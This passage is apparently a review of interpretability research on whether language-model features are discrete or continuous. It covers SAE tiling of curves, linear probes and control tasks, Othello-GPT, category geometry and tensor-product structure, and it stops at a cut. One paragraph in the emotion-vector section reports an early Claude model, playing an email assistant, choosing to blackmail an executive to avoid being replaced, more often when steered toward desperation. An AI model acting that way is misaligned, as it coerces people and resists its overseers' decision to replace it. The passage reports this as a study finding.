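*Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) challenges the weekday circle with sentences that are uncertain about the day, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." Its main set has 6,720 prompts for Llama 3.1 8B, covering every pair of days and five levels of confidence. As confidence shifts from Monday to Thursday, for example, the model's representation would pass through Tuesday and Wednesday if it followed a ring, but would cut across the middle if it mixed separate features for Monday and Thursday. However, being unsure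 between two days is different from being at a time between them, so a model could mix days in the first case and still use a ring in the second.

Nor does a circle have to come from compression within the network, as Prieto and colleagues' ring of months in raw word records showed.

### A curve for counting characters

The character count of a line of text is a whole number, but Claude 3.5 Haiku represents it along a smooth curve. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how this model predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model reads tokens, which aren't labelled with their lengths, so it has to compute how many characters the line already contains and whether the next word will fit.

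A dictionary with 10 million entries contained ten that tracked the character count. Each was active over a range of counts, such as 35–55 or 45–65 characters, and its activation rose and fell smoothly within that range. The ranges were wider at higher counts, and they overlapped, so for most counts two entries were active.

Gurnee and colleagues then averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among these averages, which lay along a twisting curve. Removing these dimensions strongly affected the model's predictions only where a line break came next. When they replaced the part of the activations that represented one count with the part that represented another, it changed whether the model broke the line.

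A linear probe could also read the count with an R² of 0.985, but this does not show that the model stores it along a straight line. On a straight line, the vectors for high counts would have to be very long to keep 150 counts distinguishable. Giving every count its own dimension would keep them distinguishable but take up 150 dimensions. A curve that bends through six dimensions keeps nearby counts distinguishable with shorter vectors than the line and fewer dimensions than one per count.

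A toy model shows how a shortage of dimensions produces these bends. Gurnee and colleagues started with 150 vectors, each similar to its neighbours and at right angles to those further away. When compressed into five dimensions as accurately as possible, the vectors formed a rippling curve. Those a moderate distance apart along the curve pointed in partly opposite directions, while those further apart were slightly similar again. The researchers found the same pattern in Claude.

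In this case, having too few dimensions produces a more tightly bent curve rather than separate units. The toy model assumes that neighbouring counts should be similar, so it explains the ripples but not why the representation is smooth. Part of the reason may be that the model has to compare counts, and it does this with a rotation that wouldn't be possible on a single number. One attention head effectively rotates the curve for the current count until it lines up with the curve for the line width at a slightly higher value, so the head responds when the line is nearly full.

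The final decision is closer to on or off. Some later dictionary entries are active only when the next word would not fit on the line. The bracket-counting model similarly turned a graded depth into a yes-or-no signal.

### How a dictionary tiles a circle

The ten counting entries cover one continuous curve, though they look like ten categories. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) calls this way of dividing a curve among dictionary entries tiling. Neuroscientists know the same arrangement from place cells, each of which fires when an animal is in one part of its surroundings.

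A circle shows why it happens. Suppose that a network represents the time of the week as a point (cos θ, sin θ), where the angle θ turns smoothly through 360° in a week. An SAE can describe this exactly with a constant vector (−1, −1) and two entries:

(cos θ, sin θ) = (−1, −1) + (1 + cos θ)(1, 0) + (1 + sin θ)(0, 1).

Both entries are active almost all the time, and neither corresponds to a particular day. Their strengths range from 0 to 2, and their total activity averages 2.

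Alternatively, the SAE could have seven entries with evenly spaced directions and use only the one nearest to the point. If the point is at an angle δ from that entry's direction, the best strength is cos δ and the squared error is sin² δ. The total activity now averages 0.97, so a sparsity penalty favours this arrangement if the reduction in the penalty outweighs the small increase in error, and a rule that allows only one active entry requires it.

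The table shows what happens as the dictionary grows, assuming that all times of the week are equally common.

| Entries | Part of the week each one covers | Strength when active | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 24 hours | 0.90–1 | 6.4% |
| 14 | 12 hours | 0.97–1 | 1.7% |
| 28 | 6 hours | 0.99–1 | 0.4% |

The network's representation is the same smooth circle in every row. With seven entries, each entry is either off or at nearly full strength, so they look like discrete concepts that someone could reasonably label Monday to Sunday. A larger dictionary makes the entries look even more discrete. A dictionary can therefore create entries that meet the on-off criterion even if nothing in the network does.

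If the SAE can use two entries at once, it can describe every point exactly. For example, a point 20° past the direction for Monday has a strength of 0.67 for Monday and 0.44 for Tuesday. As the week goes on, each entry's strength rises, then falls as the next one's rises, much like the counting entries in Claude.

Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of SAE on one layer of a real model, Llama 3.1 8B, and checked how many dictionary entries it took to rebuild the curves for properties such as temperature and age. All five kinds spread each curve over many entries, some partly redundant, rather than using the smallest possible group. For calendar years, some entries were active only for years ending in a particular digit, while others tracked the decade.

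SAEs trained on the same activations may therefore have different entries partly because they divide the same curves at different points. Bhalla and colleagues found that individual entries matched poorly across SAEs, but that the SAEs' descriptions of positions along a given curve agreed closely.

### Telling tiles from categories

Because a single tile can look like a category, researchers have to examine entries together. Entries from one curve can point in very different directions, which makes it hard to group them by direction, the most obvious method. In the seven-entry example, neighbouring entries have a cosine similarity of 0.62, while the most distant ones have −0.90. Linking each entry to its neighbours could still recover the whole circle, but the two entries in the exact description are at right angles, so this method would not link them.

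Bhalla and colleagues instead grouped entries by when they were active. They recorded each entry as on or off and fitted an Ising model, borrowed from physics, to estimate how strongly each pair is linked after accounting for all the other entries. Entries that jointly describe a curve tend to be active together, while with tiles, when one is active, the others tend not to be. A strong link of either kind suggests that two entries belong to the same group. For days, colors and temperature, this method separated the groups much better than comparing directions did. It also revealed an unexpected group that tracked how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement was.

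However, real categories can exclude one another too. If each dog has one breed, the entries for poodle and greyhound will rarely be active together, even if the network has a separate on-off feature for each. Several further checks can help:

- Plot each entry's strength against the property. Overlapping hills suggest a curve, but this requires knowing which property to plot. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* found similar hills for position in openly available models, and reports that automatic descriptions often missed what these entries did.
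- Change the size of the dictionary. Tiles may become narrower, as in the table. But Gurnee and colleagues found similar ranges in dictionaries of different sizes, perhaps because the start of the line gives the curve a fixed end, so entries that stay the same are not necessarily categories.
- Use inputs with intermediate values, such as times between two days. If the network's activations fill the gap, the boundaries between entries probably came from the dictionary. If they gather on either side, the network may have separate states.
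- Move the activations gradually from one value to another and measure the effect on the output.

Bhalla and colleagues made this last check for days, colors, temperature and other properties. The probabilities of words such as "cold", "warm" and "hot" changed smoothly and in the expected order. This shows that positions along the curve affect the model's output, but it is weaker evidence that the model normally uses the points in between. A network's output can change smoothly between two clusters even if no real input falls between them.

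The smooth changes are compatible with the sudden jumps that Janiak and colleagues found between dissimilar prompts, because a network could have sharp boundaries between unrelated subjects and smooth variation within each one.

### Which properties look discrete?

The clearest on-off features mark distinctions that are already binary in the text or the task, such as the type of a quotation mark, whether a list is nested, or whether a word fits on a line. In the last two cases, the network computes the answer from a graded quantity, so the same model contains both on-off and graded features.

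Models tend to represent quantities along lines or curves. According to Bhalla and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B represents temperature, age, formality and sentence length as lines, days as a circle, and years as a helix, which combines steady progress with repetition. Colors lie on a curved surface that represents hue and lightness. These shapes closely follow the properties, but the researchers chose properties they expected to vary continuously, so the examples don't show how common such features are.

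The hardest properties to classify as discrete or continuous are ordered ones that people usually divide into named steps, such as weekdays and levels of nesting. A model can keep the steps distinct and still represent positions between them, and whether it does may depend on the prompt. It is also unclear whether everyday categories, such as kinds of animal, are on or off or vary by degree. Binary dictionaries can describe these categories, but they would hide any differences of degree because they force each entry to be 0 or 1.

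The effect of compression also depends on the property being represented, as the contrast between uniform and Gaussian quantities in rate-distortion theory suggests. In these experiments, having too few dimensions can make the representation of a count curve more tightly, and having too few weights seems to make units less binary. The features that switch on and off mostly do so where the text or the task already requires a choice.

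## What do concept probes and human categories show?

Researchers often test whether a network represents an everyday category by labeling examples, such as words for animals and words for other things, and training a probe to distinguish them using the network's activations. Another approach compares the groups a network forms with the categories people use. In both cases people supply the categories, so a match does not show that compression produced them.

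### How a linear probe works

A linear probe takes a vector of activations h and computes the scores Ah + b, one for each category. A softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training adjusts A and b, but not the network, to make the correct labels more probable. Researchers then test the probe on new examples and count how often its most probable label is right.

A probe can be right every time even if the representation has no separate states. Suppose that a layer encodes temperature as a single number, equal to the temperature in degrees, and that the examples cover every whole degree from 0 to 40 except 20. Researchers label everything below 20 "cold" and everything above it "warm". The probe's probability for "warm" is then

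1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − 20)))

where t is the temperature and k is a weight that training adjusts.

| Temperature | Probability of "warm" if k = 1 | Probability of "warm" if k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005% | 0% |
| 19 | 27% | 0.005% |
| 21 | 73% | 99.995% |
| 30 | 99.995% | 100% |

The probe classifies every example correctly with either weight. Training tends to keep raising k because more confidence in correct answers reduces the loss, so the probe's output looks more and more like a switch. But the representation is as smooth as before, and 19 and 21 are as far apart as 29 and 31. The probe would also have reached 100% if the researchers had put the boundary at 10 or 33 degrees. Plotting the activations along the probe's direction would be more informative, since clusters would appear as separate peaks.

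### Control tasks

A probe may also succeed because it has learned the task itself rather than because the network represents the category. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this for 45 parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs. Their control task gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. These labels follow no linguistic pattern, so a probe must memorise them word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The table shows their results for the first layer of ELMo, an early language model.

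| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer added almost nothing on the real task but made the probe much better at memorising, so the probe's high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Considering selectivity can also change which layer seems to represent a property best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% vs. 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 vs. 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify individual words.

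Control tasks don't measure only the probe's capacity. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task fell substantially when the probes were applied to a random model instead of a trained one. If only the probe's capacity mattered, accuracy should have stayed the same.

The control also has to account for the specific shortcut available to a probe. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to separate successful from failed states along a model's chain of reasoning. Some positions in the chain succeed more often than others, so a probe could score well just by detecting the position. The control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. The real probes still scored higher than the control, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect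 score is 1.

Such a control would not reveal that the temperature code is smooth. If each temperature had a random label, no single boundary could fit the labels, and the probe would do only a little better than chance. The probe would therefore have high selectivity even though the representation is continuous.

Selectivity also does not show that the network uses the information the probe detects. To test this, researchers push the activations along the probe's direction, or remove that direction, and see whether the output changes. The results of removal are harder to interpret. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that removing a single direction does not test whether a network needs the information, because the information may also be present along other directions.

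### The board inside Othello-GPT

Othello-GPT is the best-known case in which researchers combined probes with interventions. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained this small transformer to predict the next move in 20 million random legal games of Othello. It received each game as a list of the squares played, without the rules or a picture of the board. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. When the researchers left out of the training data every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, the error rate on games with all four openings was still only 0.02%, so the network had not simply memorised games.

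They then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than the 27–29% on an untrained network. A probe with a hidden layer was wrong only 1.7% of the time at best, compared with about 26% on the untrained network. The probe therefore could not have computed the board by itself from the move information an untrained network preserves.

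Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board nonlinearly. But in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found a linear code for whether a piece is "mine" or "yours", where "mine" means it belongs to the player whose turn it is.

A small example shows why the labels matter so much. Suppose the owner of a disc is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and the player to move is +1 for black and −1 for white.

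| Owner | Player to move | Color of the disc |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | black |
| −1 | −1 | black |
| +1 | −1 | white |
| −1 | +1 | white |

The color depends on the product of the two numbers, so the nonlinearity came from the researchers' labels. No weighted sum of the numbers can separate the black rows from the white ones, but a hidden layer can learn the product.

Both groups also edited the network's internal representation of the board. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations step by step until their nonlinear probe decoded a different disc, while Nanda and colleagues added a probe direction at each layer. Both groups then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board and counted the illegal moves it predicted and the legal moves it missed.

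| Change to the board | Average errors without intervention | With the nonlinear probe | With a linear direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The method of Li and colleagues also worked on boards that no legal game could produce, where it cut the errors from 2.59 to 0.06. This is strong evidence that the network uses its representation of the board, though it does not always seem to need all of it. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board, and that this became more common towards the end. The network may have simpler rules for nearly full boards. The finding complicates the usual account, summarised in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), that the network first updates the board and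 then uses it to find legal moves.

The squares count as concept-like features because each matches a category people can describe and changing it has the predicted effect. But these experiments don't show whether the features are discrete, because the probes could only assign each square one of three states and the interventions were meant to change a state completely. Changing a disc's representation gradually from "yours" to "mine" would show whether the network's predictions switch suddenly, but only the distribution of ordinary activations could show whether the network has three separate states.

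A shortage of dimensions also seems an unlikely cause. Two dimensions are enough to distinguish a square's three states, so all 64 squares need at most 128, and the network has 512. The linear code doesn't depend on a deep network either, since *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found it even in a one-layer version.

### Do categories have a special geometry?

Natural categories are harder to test than board positions because there is no definitive record to check them against. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, studied the output vectors of Gemma and Llama 3. A language model has one output vector for each token, and a token becomes more probable as the final activations point more strongly along its vector. The researchers estimated a concept vector for each of over 900 categories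 from WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific, using the output vectors of the words in that category.

Their theory makes three predictions:

- Every word in a category has the same score along the category's vector, and every other word scores zero.
- The vectors for a set of categories form the corners of a shape called a polytope, such as a triangle for three categories.
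- The difference between a category and its parent is at right angles to the parent.

For example, let "animal" be (1, 0, 0), "mammal" (1, 1, 0) and "bird" (1, 0, 1). The difference between "mammal" and "animal" is (0, 1, 0), which is at right angles to "animal". Moving from "bird" to "mammal" adds (0, 1, −1). This changes the kind of animal but not the first number, which is the score for "animal".

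The first prediction amounts to an on-off code for membership, which would be important evidence of discreteness if the model had learned it. But in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue that the method gives such results for almost any category. Park and colleagues whiten the vectors before measuring angles, transforming the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction. This pushes the words' vectors towards right angles with one another.

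Suppose six words have vectors at right angles to each other, (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) for the first, (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) for the second, and so on. A made-up category contains the first three words, and its vector is their average, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0). Each member then scores 1/3 against this vector, and each other word scores 0. If the first word is made a subcategory of its own, its difference from the parent is (2/3, −1/3, −1/3, 0, 0, 0). The dot product of this difference and the parent's vector is 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0, so the two are at right angles whatever the words mean.

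Gemma 2B has more tokens than dimensions (2,048), so its token vectors can't all be at right angles to each other. But random vectors in that many dimensions are nearly at right angles, and their cosine similarities typically differ from zero by only about 0.02. Golechha and colleagues found similar right angles and polytopes for nonsense categories and for untrained output vectors. The vectors for joy and sadness were also at right angles, although one would expect them to point in opposite directions.

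A better test is to compare real hierarchies with scrambled ones. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) found that the real ones fit better. In Gemma 2B, the difference between the vectors for a category and its true parent was nearly perpendicular to the parent's vector. The angle was clearly different when the parent was assigned at random. They also tested whether the directions of greatest variation separate broad branches first, such as plants from animals, and then finer ones, such as birds from fish. Gemma fitted this pattern much better than shuffled data did, with or without whitening.

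But Nava and Wyart trace the pattern to the text, where words that are closer in WordNet appear near each other more often. They proved that this tendency is enough to produce the broad-to-fine order in an idealised hierarchy. The pattern also appeared in word2vec, an older method that builds word vectors from such co-occurrences. Gemma's hierarchy is real, so far as these results show, but it need not come from a special mechanism for categories.

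Compression still affects which distinctions a representation keeps. A word2vec embedding with fewer dimensions keeps only the directions of greatest variation, so it loses fine distinctions before broad ones. Cammarata's small image classifiers also had coarser concepts, although they had fewer neurons rather than fewer embedding dimensions. The loss of detail doesn't make the remaining features binary in either case. Nava and Wyart cite related work in which discrete attributes of words, such as gender, produce parallelograms like the one behind king − man + woman = queen, while continuous ones, such as the season, produce smooth curves. If so, the kind of structure in a representation would depend on whether the attributes in the data are discrete or continuous.

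Park and colleagues' method also covers only concepts that correspond to single tokens. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) gives "Babe Ruth", a member of the category "baseball player", as an example the method can't handle. The paper also distinguishes testing whether an edit steers a model towards a parent category from the stronger test of whether the edit fits the rest of the hierarchy.

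### Emotion concepts in Claude

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger causal evidence from a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about characters who felt that emotion. The researchers averaged the model's activations over each set of stories and subtracted the average for all emotions. They also removed directions along which activations varied strongly in neutral text. Each resulting "emotion vector" was active in new texts that involved its emotion, including texts that did not name it.

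Adding these vectors changed the model's choices. When Sofroniew and colleagues added the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity, its preference for that activity rose by an average of 212 points on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players. Adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. In one test, an early version of the model played an email assistant that could blackmail an executive over a secret affair to avoid being replaced. It chose blackmail in 22% of runs. Adding a small amount of the "desperate" vector raised this to 72%, while adding the same amount of "calm" reduced it to zero.

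The vectors match describable categories and have predictable effects, but their activation appears to vary by degree. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the study, describes prompts in which a user reports taking a dose of Tylenol. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active. There could still be on-off features at a finer level, because an emotion vector is an average and could combine several features that switch on at different doses.

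The emotions also have a continuous arrangement. The direction along which the vectors varied most ran from unpleasant to pleasant emotions and correlated with human ratings of pleasantness (r = 0.81). The direction with the next most variation correlated with intensity (r = 0.66). Sofroniew and colleagues also used k-means to sort the vectors into ten groups. The groups were sensible, such as one for sadness and grief, but k-means would return ten groups even if the vectors were spread evenly. They expect that a simple embedding of the stories or the emotion words might show a similar structure. The arrangement is therefore weak evidence about what compression did inside Claude.

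The same study contains an example of a misleading probe. The researchers looked for a record of a character's emotion that lasts even when the character hides it or talks about something else. A probe trained on dialogues chose the right emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the kind of dialogue, compared with 7% by chance. But in a large collection of ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content. The probe had probably learned peculiarities of the training dialogues.

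### Color words and the limits of efficiency

Color naming tests compression more directly, because colors vary continuously while a language has a limited number of words for them. In *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) compared the color words of many languages with the best possible naming systems under the information bottleneck. A system's complexity is the number of bits its words carry about the color the speaker has in mind, and its accuracy measures how well a listener can recover that color. The languages came close to the best achievable accuracy for their complexity. A single parameter, the weight on accuracy, accounted for much of the difference between them.

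Efficient categories can have fuzzy boundaries. Suppose green, turquoise and blue are equally common and lie one step apart on a line, and a language has only the words "green" and "blue".

| Name for turquoise | Bits per color | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Always "blue" | 0.92 | 0.17 |
| "Green" or "blue", equally often | 0.67 | 0.22 |

Inconsistent naming uses fewer bits but loses some accuracy, which may be worthwhile if bits are scarce. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) explains that the color study could account for soft categories and inconsistent naming in this way. As accuracy is given more weight, the best naming systems change abruptly at some points, but their categories also change continuously. The 2019 paper extended the approach to names for animals and household objects, and the best systems reproduced some of the order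 in which languages seem to add animal categories.

Compression can therefore help explain where the boundaries between colors fall in different languages. It doesn't explain why there are separate words, since the vocabulary is built into the model from the start. It also wouldn't explain why a network used separate color words if the network had to pick them from a codebook.

Efficiency also depends on how a naming system develops. *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier, 2023) simulates this with neural networks. When each generation learned its words from the one before (iterated learning) and also used them to communicate, the networks arrived at efficient systems similar to human ones. Neither process alone produced this result as clearly, so pressure to communicate accurately is not enough to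 explain human-like color categories in these simulations.

### Do language models compress more than people?

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison for everyday categories. It uses classic psychology experiments in which people judged 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture and birds. For more than 40 language models, the researchers grouped the items' vectors with k-means, using as many groups as there were human categories. They measured how well the groups matched the human categories on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

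Agreement averaged about 0.45 for the vectors that models assign to words before processing context, and about 0.55 at the best layer. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, matching or beating models 100 times its size. Word2vec also came close to the best scores of modern models, which fits Nava and Wyart's explanation that much of the structure comes from word co-occurrence. K-means sorts vectors into separate groups even when there are no gaps between them, so the agreement does not show that the models' categories are discrete.

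Shani and colleagues then scored the groups with the rate-distortion objective. The score is the number of bits gained about an item's identity from knowing its group, plus β times the average squared distance from the group's center. For example, dividing eight items into two groups of four gives log₂ 8 − log₂ 4 = 1 bit. Lower scores are better, and the models balanced the two terms more efficiently than people did. Shani and colleagues suggest that people keep "inefficient" categories because these preserve nuance and allow flexible reasoning.

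The measure probably favors the models. It defines spread by distances between vectors, and k-means chooses groups to keep those distances small, whereas people did not form their categories to fit a model's vectors. Suppose four items have the values 0, 1, 2 and 3. K-means would group 0 with 1 and 2 with 3, for an average squared distance of 0.25 from the group mean. If people grouped 0 with 2 and 1 with 3 because of some property the vectors don't capture, the average would be 1, although both groupings use one bit. The higher score would not mean that people had compressed the items badly by their own standards.

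The results on typicality bear more directly on discreteness. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a bat, and they are often unsure where a category ends. For most models, similarity between vectors correlated only weakly (below 0.2) with typicality judgments. However, Shani and colleagues computed these correlations from the vectors that ignore context, so later layers might represent typicality better. Membership in human categories varies by degree, so a network with strictly on-off features for "bird" or "furniture" would match the category names but not how people use the categories.

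## Do the features combine as symbols do?

If a network only adds up its features for the words in a sentence, "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs" get the same vector. Attaching each word to its role is an example of what cognitive scientists call the binding problem. Even perfectly clean on-off features for every word would not solve this problem.

One solution is to have a feature for "cats as subject" and an unrelated one for "cats as object". With 1,000 nouns and 20 grammatical positions, that takes 20,000 features, and learning one does not help the network learn the others. A system that combines nouns and positions by a rule needs only 1,000 + 20 = 1,020 parts. Reusable parts allow a much shorter description, so compression could favour symbol-like structure.

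### Tensor products

In the late 1980s, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a way for vectors to follow such a rule, the tensor product representation. It treats a structure as a set of fillers, such as words, in roles, such as subject and object. Each filler f and each role r has its own vector, and the representation of the whole structure is

h = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + … + fₙ ⊗ rₙ

The tensor product, ⊗, multiplies every number in the filler by every number in the role. If the role is (a, b), the result is the filler multiplied by a, followed by the filler multiplied by b.

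Suppose "cats" is (2, 1), "dogs" is (1, 3), the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (1, 1). The verb would need a third role, so this example leaves it out.

| | Cats chase dogs | Dogs chase cats |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | (2, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 3, 0, 0) |
| Object | (1, 3, 1, 3) | (2, 1, 2, 1) |
| Sum | (3, 4, 1, 3) | (3, 4, 2, 1) |

The first two numbers of each sum are "cats" plus "dogs", so they are the same for both sentences. The last two numbers differ because they contain only the object.

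Unbinding means recovering a filler from the sum. Subtracting the last two numbers from the first two recovers the subject. For "cats chase dogs", this gives (3, 4) − (1, 3) = (2, 1), which is "cats". Unbinding uses only fixed weighted sums, so a linear probe can do it. Unbinding is exact if no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

Binding does not require discreteness. A filler halfway between "cats" and "dogs", (1.5, 2), would work just as well in either role.

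### Replacing a network's vectors with a formula

*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* tests whether ordinary networks learn representations of this form without any built-in tensor products. Its method, DISCOVER, has three steps:

1. Train a network on a task, freeze it, and record the vectors it computes for many inputs.
2. Fit the formula W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + … + fₙ ⊗ rₙ) + b to these vectors. Training chooses the filler vectors, the role vectors, the matrix W and the constant vector b. W allows the formula to match a code even if the network stretches or rotates it.
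3. Give the formula's vectors to the rest of the network in place of its own, and count how often the whole output is still correct.

The researchers have to decide which roles to try. For lists of up to six letters, they compared five schemes.

| Role scheme | Role of Z in the list Q M Z C | Number of roles |
|---|---|---|
| Left to right | third | 6 |
| Right to left | second from the end | 6 |
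| Bidirectional | third from the start and second from the end | 21 |
| Neighbours | between M and C | 729 |
| Bag of words | present | 1 |

They trained small networks to copy a list, reverse it, or take letters alternately from its two ends. They used four designs, including a standard transformer and a "bottleneck" transformer whose second half could read only the vector at the first position, so that vector had to contain the whole list.

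With bidirectional roles, the formula's average accuracy was above 99% for 11 of the 12 combinations of design and task, and 97.3% for the twelfth, the bottleneck transformer that reversed lists. A bag of words, which ignores order, always did poorly. The neighbour scheme did worse than the bidirectional one despite having about 35 times as many roles, so having many roles does not guarantee a good fit.

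The bottleneck transformer comes closest to testing compression. Its vector had 64 numbers, while a separate dimension for each of 26 letters in each of six positions would take 156. But the formula also fitted the standard transformer, which has a separate vector for each letter and so doesn't have to fit the whole list into one. The researchers did not vary the size of the vectors, so these results don't show whether the shortage of dimensions mattered.

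In another task, the networks only had to put letters into alphabetical order. The original order is irrelevant to this task, so an ideal information bottleneck would discard it. The bag of words fitted these networks reasonably well, but the bidirectional scheme fitted better for most designs, which suggests that the networks kept some information they did not need.

### Whole sentences in one vector

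In a language model, the vector for a period can depend on the whole sentence before it. The researchers took these vectors from five layers of seven models, ranging from GPT-2 XL to the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. They first trained a separate network to reconstruct the preceding text from the period's vector alone. The network was always right for simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet". Its accuracy was typically over 85% for lists of three to five nouns and over 50% for more complex sentences, where every word had to be correct.

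The researchers then gave this reading network the formula's vectors instead. For simple sentences, a formula with roles for subject, verb and object gave perfect results. For lists, 12 bidirectional roles worked about as well as the real vectors, and better than 301 roles based on the preceding word. For complex sentences, roles based on word position worked better than grammatical roles, even when they retrained the reading network to produce a grammatical analysis. The periods therefore seem to record mainly word order.

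The reading network often did better with the formula's vectors than with the real ones it had trained on. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, the reading network's accuracy on complex sentences was 96% with the formula's vectors and 71% with the real ones. According to the paper, this is because the model approximates a symbolic structure and the formula removes the noise. This would fit limitivism, the view that neural networks are approximately, but not exactly, symbol systems.

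But some of this "noise" may be information that the language model uses for other purposes. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, fitted the same kind of formula to simple sentences. The formula explained over 90% of the variance in the vectors of three embedding models, but only "over 60%" in the period vectors of three language models. A formula can contain all the information a reading network needs and still leave out a substantial part of the vector.

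### Editing one part of a structure

The reading network is not part of the language model, so its success does not show that the model uses the structure. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* therefore reports a test inside GPT-OSS. The model did arithmetic, solved syllogisms, predicted the output of short programs, and rewrote sentences in three ways, such as turning them into questions. The researchers replaced the model's vectors at every layer for the part of the prompt that varied.

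The best formula treated each token's vector as representing the token and everything before it, and used roles designed for the task, such as "adjective modifying the object". With this formula, accuracy on all six tasks was within 2.4 percentage points of the model's own.

A tensor product also predicts how to edit one part of a structure: subtract one product of filler and role, then add another. In the example above, "cats chase dogs" becomes "cats chase cats" like this:

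(3, 4, 1, 3) − (1, 3, 1, 3) + (2, 1, 2, 1) = (4, 2, 2, 1)

The researchers made such edits in GPT-OSS. Changing the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8, for instance, should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time. They also moved "polite" from the object of a sentence to the subject, so that the model responded as if "the economists stopped the polite tourists" had been "the polite economists stopped the tourists". Moving adjectives this way worked 98% of the time. The average success rate across 31 types of edit was 90.3%.

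The edits might have changed only a word's position in the sequence rather than its grammatical role. To test this, the researchers used pairs of sentences such as these:

- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian."
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian."

In both sentences, moving "popular" to the last noun takes it from the fifth word to the eighth. But in the first sentence it moves from a phrase about the subject to the object, and in the second it moves from the object to a phrase about the object. If only position mattered, the edit for one sentence should also work on the other. Across eight comparisons, edits worked 94–100% of the time on the matching type of sentence and 0–61% of the time on the other type. Edits worked on the other type most often when relative clauses were involved, so position may still play some part.

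### Combinations the formula has not seen

A good fit alone does not show that a network combines fillers and roles by a rule. The researchers showed this by building a network with a random, unrelated vector for every pair of letter and position. DISCOVER fitted it well because its formula also allows a separate learned vector for each pair.

They therefore left some pairs out of DISCOVER's training, such as C in third place, and tested it on lists that contained them. If the network's vectors for these pairs are unrelated to its vectors for other pairs, the formula can at best show which letters and positions are left over. A random matching of n letters to n positions is correct one time in n!, which is 1 in 6 for three unseen pairs and 1 in 120 for five.

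DISCOVER failed completely on the network with unrelated vectors, but it usually did much better than guessing on real networks. In preliminary tests on three of the language models, it scored 86–90% with five unseen pairs. For GPT-OSS, it beat guessing on every task except arithmetic, where it scored 43% in a preliminary test with two unseen pairs, below the 50% expected from guessing.

The results for the three language models depended on a penalty that encouraged DISCOVER to use fewer dimensions for its fillers and roles. Without the penalty, accuracy was 0%. Here, compression produced reusable parts in the formula rather than in the network. But the penalty probably did not create the regularity, because DISCOVER failed on the network that had none.

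These pairs were new only to DISCOVER, so success does not show that the network can handle combinations missing from its own training data. Networks often do badly on such combinations. In the paper's example, networks whose training data included "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. The paper suggests that training may arrange the vectors for familiar combinations systematically without giving the network a way to extend the pattern. Such a network would meet the criterion of reuse by rule only for combinations in its training data.

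### What a good fit leaves open

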